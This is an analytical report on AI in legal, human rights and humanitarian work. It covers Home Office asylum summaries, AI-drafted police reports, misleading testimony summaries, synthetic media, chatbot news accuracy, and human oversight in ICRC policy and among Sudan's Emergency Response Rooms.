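Kate Chatfield, head of the California Public Defenders Association, supported the AI disclosure bill because police narratives too often "become the default truth". *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from Senator Jesse Arreguín's office, quotes her alongside the senator's view that AI saves officers time but needs guardrails.

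### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise interviews in which people describe the persecution they fled. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. A second tool finds and summarises information about conditions in claimants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results of small pilots of both tools.

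Caseworkers who had the interview summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript than a comparison group. The country information tool saved 37 minutes per case. All these times were self-reported. Specialists checked every interview summary for accuracy before caseworkers saw it, and removed the 9% of summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. In a sample of final decisions, quality was similar with and without the tool.

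The result on quality shows little about how well caseworkers decide when a faulty summary reaches them, because they never saw the summaries that specialists had judged faulty. The designers also left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said that this reduced the time they saved. In a survey with 26 responses, 77% found that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information.

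The interview tool became operational on 27 April 2026. *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026), states that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Specialists no longer check every summary. They checked only 0.3% of those produced between April and July, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that wants both tools suspended.

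EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the first assessment covered 203 summaries, out of an estimated 70,000 cases, and failed 45 of them, or 22%. Specialists examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, which is 15% of the 203. The Open Rights Group acknowledges that the exact procedure is unclear, so specialists may have been stricter than in the pilot.

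The small share checked has little effect on the precision of the estimated error rate, which depends mainly on the number of summaries in the sample. If specialists chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28% by the first assessment, or between 11% and 20% if only the 30 second-stage failures count. The small share matters much more to the claimants. In the pilot, specialists removed faulty summaries before anyone used them, but now they check so few that they can catch very few of the faulty ones. If the sample is representative, roughly 10,000 to 16,000 of the 70,000 summaries were unfit for use.

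The Home Office can reply that caseworkers read the transcript anyway. If they do, a bad summary does less harm, though it may still influence how they read the rest. But the 32% saving still needs an explanation. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, so they may save time by not rereading a transcript they already know. They may also be skimming the transcript. A log of which pages they open, and for how long, would help distinguish these explanations.

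Claimants could catch some errors in the AI summaries of their asylum interviews. A woman who said that soldiers came twice, for example, would notice if the summary said they came once. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that claimants may correct the interview record but never see the summary. The Home Office also does not tell them when it uses the tools. Three barristers commissioned by the Open Rights Group concluded in March 2026 that this secrecy is likely to be unlawful. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports their argument that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the AI and give them the summaries. No court has to accept that opinion, but the practical case for showing claimants the summaries is strong.

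The investigation also questioned whether the tools speed up the system. Monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. The minutes saved in the pilot are therefore hard to find in the overall figures. Staffing and the mix of cases may have changed too, so these figures don't show that the tools slowed anyone down.

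The official borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The data protection regulator is investigating the Home Office's refusal to disclose how staff use its asylum tools and how they learned to use them. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4, which WIRED identifies as the basis of both tools, in January. A replacement may make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office will have to measure them again. A minister confirmed in August that the department has stopped testing the country information tool.

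### How to make a draft checkable

Links from sentences to sources, which let the investigator hear the refugee's hesitation about the launcher, would also make the asylum summaries much faster to check. Where a recording exists, each link should open that instead of the transcript, because transcription software may have dropped a pause or got a name wrong. Checking a 30-sentence summary at 20 seconds per sentence would take ten minutes, so a caseworker who had saved 23 minutes would still be 13 minutes ahead.

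A person still has to decide whether each linked passage supports its sentence, because a model can attach a genuine passage to a claim that goes well beyond it. Links also don't show what a summary leaves out, so the software could highlight the parts of the transcript that no sentence links to. Most of a two-hour interview would be highlighted, so the reviewer would still have a lot to skim, but by looking for names, dates and accusations she might find the refugee's account of the second missile.

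Organisations should keep the first draft together with the prompt, the program's version and settings, the source files, and each later edit with the editor's name. One poor instruction in a prompt can cause the same error in thousands of reports. If the prompt asks for a short and confident summary, for example, the model may leave out every witness's doubts. The Home Office has refused to publish its prompts. Version records let an agency find all the reports that a newly discovered fault may have affected. Running the program again later is a poor substitute for saving the first draft, because the same prompt can produce different text and the vendor may have withdrawn the model.

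Keeping drafts is risky because a leak could expose an invented accusation or the name of a witness who asked for anonymity. Organisations can limit this risk by restricting who may open the drafts and logging each time someone does. Deleting the drafts would remove the only record of what the model wrote.

Reports should also separate observation from inference. In the example of the valves, the analyst could have written one line on what the manifest listed, another on what the intercepted message contained, and a third presenting the connection between them as an inference. A commander would have known to question the third line. A police report should likewise separate what the officer saw, what other people told the officer, and what the program took from the audio. A model can suggest how to label each statement, but it may label its own guess as an observation. The reviewer can test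 a label by asking which person or device recorded the fact.

Finally, someone who has examined the sources should sign. SB 524 makes officers vouch for the facts but doesn't make them state how they checked. A more informative signed statement would list the recordings the signer played and the sentences they checked against those recordings. No single person can do this for a 300-page inquiry report, so each investigator can sign for the passages they checked. The head of the inquiry can then confirm that every passage has such a signature, since unsigned passages should not be released.

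### AI evidence at trial

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert must have applied those methods reliably. A party might avoid this test by presenting a program's analysis without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the test to such analysis too, with an exception for the output of simple scientific instruments.

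The federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025, over the Justice Department's objection, and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule still needs approval from the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, and from the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

Even then, the proposal would miss most AI-drafted police reports. It covers output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, such as a program's conclusion that two recordings contain the same voice. An officer's account of an arrest is ordinary testimony, and in federal criminal trials prosecutors generally have to call the officer as a witness instead of relying on the report. The report has more influence earlier, when prosecutors choose the charges and defendants decide whether to plead guilty. Most American criminal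 cases end in a plea, so a defence lawyer may never get to question the officer about the draft.

The defence therefore needs to be able to inspect the records behind a report before the defendant makes that decision. SB 524 covers only some of them:

| Record | What it can reveal | What SB 524 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Original footage | Whether events happened as the report describes | Police must identify the footage used |
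| First AI draft | What the officer changed or left in place | Police must keep it |
| Name of the program | Which accuracy tests are relevant | The report must include it |
| Name of the person who used the AI | Whom to question | Police must record it |
| Transcript the program worked from | Misheard words and confused speakers | No specific requirement |
| Prompt, version and settings | Causes of repeated errors | No specific requirement |
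| Later edits | Who changed a statement, and when | No specific requirement |

SB 524 does not itself entitle the defence to the first draft, so lawyers have to request it under the usual disclosure rules, but they at least know from the notice on the report that a draft exists. The law does not cover the transcript, which is a serious omission. If the software attributed a passenger's words to the driver, the draft would show the mistake but not its cause, and the lawyer would have to find the right moment in the footage to prove the error.

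Defence lawyers may have very little time for this. Some public defenders in Louisiana, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have had as many as 1,000 clients. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator across the United States. They thought AI was most promising for reviewing evidence, where it could transcribe, summarise and connect large volumes of digital records. The interviewees thought it was least promising for courtroom work and defence strategy, which depend on judgement and relationships with clients.

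Of the 17 interviewees, 59% had not used AI in their professional work. Some could not afford the tools, and others worked in offices that restricted their use. Everyone's main concern was confidentiality. They would not enter anything that identified a client into a system without formal approval or a strict confidentiality review, and many wanted a system that kept the data in-house. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but other offices with tight budgets seem likely to face the same obstacles.

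Cheong and colleagues also warn that bias could distort transcripts of prison phone calls in African American English. A defence office that relied on such a transcript might miss an alibi, and a prosecutor might see a confession that nobody made. Unchecked AI has already put fabricated citations into legal filings. By April 2026, one tracker that Cheong and colleagues cite had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified such citations. Most involved people without a lawyer, but the tracker also listed 509 lawyers and 16 judges.

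The interviewees wanted mandatory human verification, while Cheong and colleagues dispute that a lawyer must manually verify every output. A lawyer can quickly check a minute of video that the program flags. Footage it passes over is a harder problem, as it is in large archives, and her client may plead guilty because neither she nor the program noticed an important moment.

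## Presenting findings to the public

Most people who hear about the market strike will do so through a press release, a short video or a chatbot's answer, and will never open the case file. After investigators have checked the facts, editors still have to decide which testimonies come first, how much of each to keep, and how to translate and illustrate them. AI can help with all of this.

Suppose a group has collected 200 witness statements, of which 150 describe soldiers driving people off their land and eight describe killings. A language model asked to pick "the three most powerful testimonies" will probably pick three killings. All three accounts may be true, but readers will think the campaign consisted mainly of murder, and the 150 displaced families will hardly appear. An editor could defend leading with the killings because they are the gravest crimes, but should know what the other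 197 statements contain. The editor should also ask the three witnesses for consent again, because someone who agreed to appear on page 140 of a report may not want to appear in the headline.

A group that leaves this choice to software also loses the chance to debate it. *Generative AI Guide for Civil Society* (Oh, Koh and Chang, 2025) warns that drafting a statement with AI can cut out the internal deliberation through which activists develop their skills.

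### A true summary that misleads

In this invented testimony, a baker from the same town describes her son's death:

> There were army trucks by the mosque that morning. In the afternoon two men in green jackets came into the shop. The army wears those jackets, but so does the militia. One of them hit my daughter, and my son pushed him. They dragged my son outside. Then I heard a shot. I was behind the counter and did not see who fired. When I came out they had gone, and my son was lying dead in the street.

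A language model condenses it:

> There were army trucks in the town that morning. In the afternoon, two men in army-style jackets entered the witness's shop. Her son pushed one of them, and they dragged him outside. Then there was a shot. The men left her son dead in the street.

A reviewer who checks each sentence of the summary against the linked recording will approve all five. But most readers will conclude that soldiers killed a man who had attacked one of them. The baker doesn't know whether the men were soldiers, she didn't see who fired, and her son pushed a man who had just hit his sister. The summary never states that the army killed him, so the reviewer has no false sentence to correct.

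It works better to have one person read only the summary and another read the full statement, then ask both the same questions about who killed him, who used violence first, and how the witness knows. If their answers differ, the summary needs revision. In this case, about twenty words would fix it.

Translation can cause the same problem with a single word. Spanish speakers say *lo mataron*, literally "they killed him", even when they don't know who did it. After a sentence about soldiers, the English "they" seems to mean the soldiers. In Turkish, *vurdu* usually presents a shooting as known fact, while *vurmuş* signals that the speaker heard about or inferred it. If both become "shot", the reader can't tell an eyewitness from someone repeating a neighbour's story. A reviewer who reads only the English won't notice either change.

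### Amnesty's pictures of Colombia

In spring 2023 Amnesty International's Norwegian branch marked the second anniversary of a major protest in Colombia with AI-generated pictures of police brutality. The abuses were real, and PetaPixel's *‘It Devalues Photographers’* (2023) cites a UN report that held police responsible for at least 28 deaths. Amnesty said it had consulted partner organisations in Colombia and used AI to protect protesters, because those who had shown their faces were still at risk. A small disclaimer on the pictures read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence", according to Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*.

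The pictures drew heavy criticism anyway. Sam Gregory, the head of WITNESS, said that fakes put pressure on journalists and human rights defenders to prove that real footage is real. The media scholar Roland Meyer objected that the pictures devalued the work of photographers who had documented such abuses for decades and whose images had probably been used to train the software. The Guardian noticed that the stripes of a Colombian flag were in the wrong order. Amnesty deleted the pictures because the dispute was distracting from the victims. It had no policy on AI images at the time and promised not to use them again until it had one.

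Amnesty had labelled the AI-generated pictures and talked to local partners, which is more than many organisations do. But the pictures were not evidence of anything, and much of the harm fell on other people, including activists whose genuine videos governments already dismiss as fake. Blurring the faces in real photographs would have protected the same protesters and shown real events.

### Synthetic faces for real witnesses

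The case for synthetic media is much stronger when it alters a real recording. For the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), the filmmakers digitally replaced the faces of people fleeing anti-gay persecution with the faces of volunteers. The speakers' own expressions remain, so viewers can see a man hesitate, which a black bar would hide. When one speaker, Maxim Lapunov, decides to go public, the volunteer's face dissolves into his. Participants in a workshop described by WITNESS (2023) gave the film as an example of how AI could protect people at risk, and suggested AI avatars for whistleblowers and activists.

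WITNESS published its own guidance two months after the Amnesty dispute. In it, anlen and Vazquez Llorente (2023) ask for consent, disclosure that viewers can notice and understand, and care not to damage the credibility or safety of other people who document abuses. They also want organisations to consider whether someone could reverse a mask and reveal the face. They oppose using AI to generate people and events when real footage is obtainable, and say AI should not edit the words or tone of a survivor's testimony by itself.

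*Welcome to Chechnya* fits these criteria well. Amnesty's pictures more or less met the criterion on disclosure, but not the one on harm to others. Investigators who replace a witness's face can also keep the original recording and, if the witness agrees, show it to a court, whereas a generated picture of a protest has only a prompt behind it.

When an avatar reads out a written statement, the words are the witness's, but any tremor in the voice comes from the software. WITNESS accepts artistic visualisations of testimony if the audience knows what they are. Even so, a group would be wise to choose a flat voice, because a sob added by the software changes how people judge the account.

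### Labels and credits

The word "AI" on a picture could mean that someone adjusted the colours or that the whole scene is invented. In November 2026, *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a more detailed credit. Fifteen online content creators each uploaded three images about the US–Iran conflict to a mock social media feed. They had to name the AI technique, and could also explain its purpose, attach the original and mark the altered area. Fifteen other people, acting as viewers, looked at three posts with fully generated images, three with partly altered images and three with originals. They could open the credits and blur the AI-made parts.

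In 26 of 135 ratings, viewers approved of the credit but still distrusted the picture. In a survey afterwards, they rated the credibility of the fully generated example 1.53 out of 5, the partly altered one 2.33 and the one without AI 4.27. The pictures also showed different things, so AI may not explain the whole gap. All 30 participants lived in the United States. One viewer trusted a post about graves less because the AI editing seemed "inauthentic and unnecessary". If a human rights group uses AI to sharpen a genuine photograph of graves and make it more striking, the loss of trust may outweigh the benefit.

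The credits were unreliable. Given the same fully generated picture of an airstrike, nine creators labelled it a simulated scene, two called it a visual enhancement, and one chose "audio cleanup", although it was a still image. Nine creators attached a source image to another picture that came with no original. LeeYouk found no proof of deliberate deception, but a completed form can be wrong even when it looks transparent. Anyone checking a credit therefore has to know how the picture was made.

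LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Li and Lu found that people responded better to generated news images when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money, though real photographs still did more for trust in the organisation. Because disclosure can reduce trust, the decision to disclose shouldn't belong to someone whose job is to maximise clicks.

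A group also cannot rely on a platform to pass on its label, which is harder to lose if it is written as text inside the picture. An audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard AI markers.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend", the gain to a wrongdoer who can call real evidence fake because everybody knows that fakes exist. The commander whose brigade hit the market doesn't have to show that the video is fake. It is enough if viewers think it could be. In terms of probability,

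$$\frac{P(\text{strike} \mid \text{video})}{P(\text{no strike} \mid \text{video})} = \frac{P(\text{strike})}{P(\text{no strike})} \times \frac{P(\text{video} \mid \text{strike})}{P(\text{video} \mid \text{no strike})}$$

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the strike happened, then watches a video of it. If such a video is 100 times as likely to exist after a real strike as without one, the viewer's estimate should rise to 96%. If the viewer thinks anyone could have forged the video and puts the ratio at 5, the estimate should rise only to 56%. An independent satellite image of the crater, with a ratio of 10, would then raise it to 93%. So a second source may counter a denial more effectively than a long defence of the first.

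The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals fake, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. Calling the story fake raised support for the politician when the scandal came as a written report, but made little difference when there was video. The video result offers limited reassurance because the experiments predate cheap, convincing AI video.

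General warnings about fakes can make matters worse. In two survey experiments by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow, warnings about deepfakes didn't help people spot manipulated political videos, but did make them doubt genuine ones. Labels can have a similar side effect. According to LeeYouk, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated pictures, but made people more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI ones. Illustrating a true finding with a labelled AI-generated image may therefore make the public less likely to believe it.

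None of these experiments tested how people respond to evidence of war crimes, and someone with a cousin in the town may react differently from an American survey participant. Still, the group with the market video would do better to explain how it checked this clip than to add a general warning about deepfakes.

### When readers ask a chatbot

Many readers will never see the label or the careful wording, because they will ask an AI assistant what happened. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites this year's Digital News Report, in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news and only 37% trusted the news overall. In the article, a representative of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) complained that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences.

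For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from four AI assistants. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% had serious sourcing errors and 20% had major accuracy errors.

The latest large test is *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked four models with web search, as they stood in May 2026, 3,135 questions about politics and current events, and used AI judges to check each factual claim in the answers.

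| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |

Small error rates add up over a long answer, as they did over the five statements needed to name the brigade. If errors were independent, a rate of 4.3% over 17 claims would put at least one error in about 53% of answers. Claude's actual figure was 41%, presumably because errors cluster in some answers. Claude made these errors even though it cited the best sources on average.

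These percentages are approximate, because human experts agreed only moderately about which claims were false, and the AI judge rejected some claims that the experts accepted. But senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these disputed claims and found that the judge was right or the matter was ambiguous in 60% of them. One answer, for example, stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained, which is the same kind of error as leaving out the baker's remark about the militia.

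In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied why chatbots get the news wrong. For two weeks in February, they asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories in six languages. The best four got more than 90% right. In a one-day comparison, accuracy across the group was 16 to 17 percentage points lower when the chatbots had to answer without options. More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong source or nothing useful. Attributing a fact to the wrong person or place accounted for 4.5%, and dropping a word like "proposed" for 1.5%.

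Chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. According to a BBC Hindi article, Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots used English pages and answered 10–12%. A chatbot could likewise take the death toll in the market from an early English news story instead of the local group's later count. Suzgun and colleagues expect worse results for outlets that are harder to find than the BBC, which would include most human rights groups.

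Readers also ask questions that rest on false premises. When the researchers added a subtle falsehood to a question, models that had scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored between 19% and 70%, and the most susceptible model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Yet *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. According to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), one of the 30 questions was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot identified the false premise.

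The two results are compatible because chatbots can find the corrections that fact-checkers publish of famous propaganda, but nobody has published a correction of the idea that soldiers shot the baker's son. A group can help by posting a short page of questions and answers online in the local languages and stating plainly there that the witness did not see who fired. If the group offers its own chatbot, it should test it with questions like "Why did the army kill the baker's son?" before releasing it.

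### Truth commissions and memory work

A truth commission is a temporary official body that investigates a period of past abuse, usually after a war or dictatorship, and publishes an account of it. Courts use testimony mainly to find out what happened, but part of a truth commission's purpose is to let people tell their stories. A summary can therefore be accurate and still fail the person who gave the testimony.

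In *Artificial Intelligence and Transitional Justice*, written for the organisation Impunity Watch, Teo (2025) wants victims' needs and choices to come before saving time and money. Teo sees unused potential for AI in documentation and outreach, but wants institutions to be willing to decide against using it where it would do disproportionate harm to human rights.

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission took about 21,000 statements in the 1990s, and roughly one in ten of the people who gave them testified in public. The anthropologist Richard Wilson described how the demands of the commission's database gradually changed the interviews. At first, staff let people tell their stories, but by the end they used a short questionnaire. A language model might have helped, since witnesses could have spoken freely and the model could have sorted their accounts into categories afterwards.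 But it could also have made 21,000 different accounts sound alike.

Yazir Henri, a former fighter in the ANC's armed wing, told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that police had threatened to kill his family, that he then led them to a comrade, and that they killed the comrade. He later objected that others had retold his account without his consent, sometimes as the story of a betrayer. People did this without AI, but AI can now produce such retellings in any number.

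A commission could read each summary back to the witness before publishing it. At 20 minutes each, 21,000 summaries would take 7,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work, which a national commission can probably fund. The baker could then insist on keeping the sentence about the militia, or refuse to let a model condense her words at all. She has authority over how the commission tells her experience, but she couldn't decide that the army was guilty, because the commission has to answer for what it finds about other people.

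Memory projects outside commissions raise similar questions. In Argentina, the art project IAbuelas uses AI to combine photographs of parents whom the dictatorship made disappear, producing images of how their stolen children might look as adults. The WITNESS case study *How much transparency does an artist need to provide* (Partnership on AI) found no publicly reported harm, but describes harm as a serious possibility when such projects lack prior consent or do not make clear that the images are synthetic. The grandmothers who have searched for these children since the 1970s pointed out that only a DNA test can establish who someone is. Without that explanation, a man who resembles one of the pictures might believe he has found his parents.

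### Decisions that need a named person

Nobody has to sign for the timing of subtitles or the first draft of a translation, but someone does have to sign for each of five decisions, because a mistake in any of them can wrong a particular person even when the text reads well.

- **Selection.** An editor who has read well beyond the model's shortlist chooses which testimonies lead and notes why.
- **Blame.** Someone who knows the case file checks who the reader will think did what, in the headline and captions as well as the text.
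- **Certainty.** The same person makes sure that "reasonable grounds to believe" hasn't become "proved" on the way to a social media post.
- **Disclosure.** Someone who knows how each image, voice and translation came about decides what the audience must know, and checks that the credit is correct.
- **Correction.** Someone receives complaints, from the baker or from an officer she never meant to accuse, and can change or withdraw the account.

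One person may do all five in a small group. Their name doesn't have to be public, since publishing it could make them a target, but colleagues and witnesses need to know whom to call. They also need the power to delay a release and enough time to read the testimony. After a correction, they should ask the main chatbots about the case again, including in the local language, because a chatbot may keep repeating the old version from a copy on someone else's website.

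## Human control in humanitarian work

The families who lived around the bombed market also need water, shelter and news of missing relatives. Aid organisations work from documents too, such as lists of households, maps of damaged homes and reports to donors. A family left off a list may get no food, and a district may get no clinic if nobody reports its needs.

Four principles guide aid work. Humanity means relieving suffering wherever it occurs, and impartiality means helping people according to need alone. Neutrality means taking no side in a conflict. Independence means keeping decisions free of the political aims of governments and donors. An organisation can unintentionally breach these principles through its software. If a program ranks villages by the number of messages they send, it favours those with phone coverage over those in greater need. Haas (2025) points out in *How AI learns,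 and what it misses* that much of the data behind AI was never meant for humanitarian use.

### What the rules ask of the person who decides

The ICRC wants people to stay in control of weapons and has applied the same idea to its own work. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, first published in 2019, which covers AI in both warfare and humanitarian action, the ICRC calls for human control and judgement in decisions with serious consequences. According to Staehelin's *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI* (2025), the ICRC uses image recognition to help identify missing people from photographs of documents and military identity tags. Its staff also have a chatbot for finding information and drafting reports.

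In 2024 the ICRC adopted a policy on its own use of AI, *Building a Responsible Humanitarian Approach*. Before adopting an AI tool, staff must define the problem, establish that the tool is necessary to solve it, and test the tool. Where an error could harm the people the ICRC serves, staff must oversee the system's training, inputs and outputs for as long as it is in use. If they cannot reduce a risk enough, the ICRC rejects or withdraws the tool. Responsibility for a decision made with AI always stays with the ICRC or the staff who used the tool.

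The policy also rules out some uses, including social scoring, building face databases from scraped images, and detecting emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The list closely follows the EU AI Act's prohibited practices. In *Trying to square the circle*, ICRC policy adviser Devidal (2024) suggests a simpler test: an organisation that cannot explain when, why and how it uses an AI system should probably not use it. A team could pass this test without understanding how the model works internally, so it would still need evidence that the model is accurate.

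The ICRC describes its AI policy as aspirational. The policy provides for consultation, opt-outs and complaint procedures only where they are relevant and feasible. The ICRC's data protection rules, by contrast, are binding, and someone whose data it mishandled can take a complaint to a commission.

The clause on suppliers may be the hardest to comply with. It excludes companies that directly take part in activities contributing to armed conflict, or whose work is closely tied to the military activities of a warring party. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the United States has since fought a war with Iran. A strict reading would therefore exclude several leading models. The policy suggests considering open-source tools, some of which an organisation can run on its own computers.

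In 2022, the heads of UN organisations endorsed ethical principles for AI that apply to bodies such as the World Food Programme and the refugee agency UNHCR. Under these principles, as under Article 14 of the AI Act, staff should be able to decide not to use a system or to override its result. They should not leave life-and-death decisions, or others that affect fundamental rights, to AI, and these would surely include deciding which families receive food in a famine. Under the principles, organisations should also tell people when AI has informed a decision that affects their rights, and give them the reasons.

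The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which includes the ICRC and the national societies, has drafted a resolution that focuses on the people who receive aid. The June version, *Principled and accountable use of information and communication technologies* (2026), which the Movement's Council of Delegates was to consider, would commit members to consulting affected people about which tools to use, "whether analogue or digital", and to building ways for them to give feedback. It also encourages members to share what they learn when technology fails. On AI, it calls only for "human-centred" systems with guardrails, which gives very little guidance to a worker faced with a doubtful list.

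According to Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre, participants in a round table on AI at a Beijing symposium agreed that legal and ethical responsibility cannot shift to machines. Hardly anyone in the humanitarian sector disputes this, but it is much harder to say what the responsible person can check during a war.

### Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

*Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies people who have to check AI output in wartime. Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms are a network of more than 700 volunteer groups with over 26,000 members, named after the WhatsApp chats in which they first organised. Their services include community kitchens and medical help. Fighting began in April 2023. This year, 33.7 million people in Sudan need urgent aid, and 37% of health facilities are not functioning.

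Two members of the research team belong to the network. The team surveyed 89 volunteers, of whom 49 used generative AI in their work, 30 did not and 10 were unsure. In August and September 2026, the team interviewed 15 volunteers (nine users and six non-users) for 45 to 60 minutes each. The 49 users most often mentioned translation (22), data analysis (21) and social media posts (20). ChatGPT was the most common tool, and 43 of the 49 used it or another model on their own phones. Of the 30 non-users, eight did not know how to use AI, seven distrusted its output and five had unreliable internet.

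All 89 volunteers also responded to statements about AI and their working conditions:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output usually needs verification | 71% | 12% | 17% |
| Urgent situations still require human review | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Inaccurate output could harm the people we help | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| AI understands the local context in Sudan | 49% | 17% | 34% |
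| AI information is usually accurate | 42% | 24% | 35% |
| I can charge my devices when I need to | 47% | 13% | 39% |
| My internet connection is stable enough | 45% | 17% | 38% |

Most volunteers wanted to check AI output, but fewer than half had the electricity and internet to do so reliably. More than a quarter did not think wrong output could harm anyone they helped, which is worrying because the network handles food and medicine.

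In the interviews, volunteers described working when they could not reach the usual expert. One man was inspecting the solar panels at a dialysis centre alone, without a measuring tape, and doubted that he could return safely. He gave Gemini photographs and asked whether shadows would fall on the panels. In this case, he was later able to raise the question with the engineer responsible, who had already taken shadows into account.

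Another volunteer imagined a girl having a seizure in a shelter when fighting meant that a trip to the doctor would put her life at risk. He would turn to AI because nobody else could help, but the fighting would also keep a doctor from checking whether the AI's advice was dangerous. Ali and colleagues see this as the central problem, since AI was often most useful to volunteers when its output was hardest to verify.

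For ordinary work, the volunteers had sensible checks. One who used AI for financial reports checked the figures down to the smallest fraction and said that whoever submits a report is responsible for its mistakes. Another said that the user, the team or another responsible person reviewed the output before anyone acted on it. A medical coordinator let AI organise material but asked volunteers and residents what the community needed. A project planner treated AI's cost estimates as rough indicators, because a project that costs $600 one week may cost more the next if the exchange rate moves.

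War interfered with these checks. Power cuts and lost connections delayed tasks and created backlogs. Often one person knew the neighbourhood, another had the working phone or paid account, and a third had the skill to review the result. If any of them went offline, the check had to wait. Some volunteers could not safely carry a phone. One who worked near the front line hid his phone or left it behind, and did not have it when armed men arrested him. These men searched phones and could treat a message or an online search as support for the enemy.

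Fear of exposure also limited what people entered into the software. One volunteer refused to upload handwritten lists of women who had received help, even to have them typed up. Another asked AI for a general project description, then added names and budgets by hand. Three others said they kept similar limits but described methods that seemed to involve uploading names, numbers or original records. Ali and colleagues could not establish whether these volunteers had removed identifying details first. A policy that relies on each tired volunteer to remember the limits will probably fail sometimes.

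Donors added a different pressure. One team wrote its own proposal and used AI to organize the text and make tables. The donor then told the team it suspected AI had written the whole project. The study does not report that the team lost the grant, but such suspicions could give volunteers a reason to hide their use of AI. Nobody would then know which passages to check. Ali and colleagues want donors to judge a report by the evidence for its claims. That seems right, particularly for volunteers who write in English only because their funders read it.

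The findings do not represent the whole network, because recruitment went through existing contacts and taking part usually required a connection. All but one interviewee declined to share their screen, for security and privacy reasons. The study therefore describes how volunteers say they use and check AI, but it cannot show how often the AI was wrong or how many errors they caught.

### Damage assessment from satellite images

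Accuracy is easier to measure for maps of damaged buildings. The World Food Programme and Google Research developed SKAI, which detects damage in satellite images. Ali and colleagues list its reported use after the 2022 floods in Pakistan and the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye. The best figures for the method come from another system, which Caleb Robinson and colleagues at Microsoft used with the American Red Cross to map damage after a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023. People labelled examples in the new images, and a model trained on them classified the remaining buildings. The process took less than two hours per satellite scene.

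When the researchers compared the map with data collected on the ground, the model had a recall of 80% and a precision of 86% for damaged buildings. In a town with 1,000 damaged buildings, a model with these rates would flag

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.80}{0.86} \approx 930$$

buildings, of which 800 would be damaged and 130 would not. It would miss 200. This is an impressive result for two hours' work, and relief teams could start with the 800. But if the map also decided who received repair money, the families in the other 200 would get nothing.

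A human check of a model's damage map would help less than it seems, because an analyst who uses the same satellite image may approve the model's mistakes. Thomas Manzini and colleagues (2025) compared damage labels that people assigned from satellite images with labels assigned from drone images for 15,814 buildings after three American hurricanes. The labels disagreed for 29% of the buildings, and those from satellite images showed significantly less damage. A house with a collapsed wall can look intact from above, but a neighbour could see the damage from the street and correct the map.

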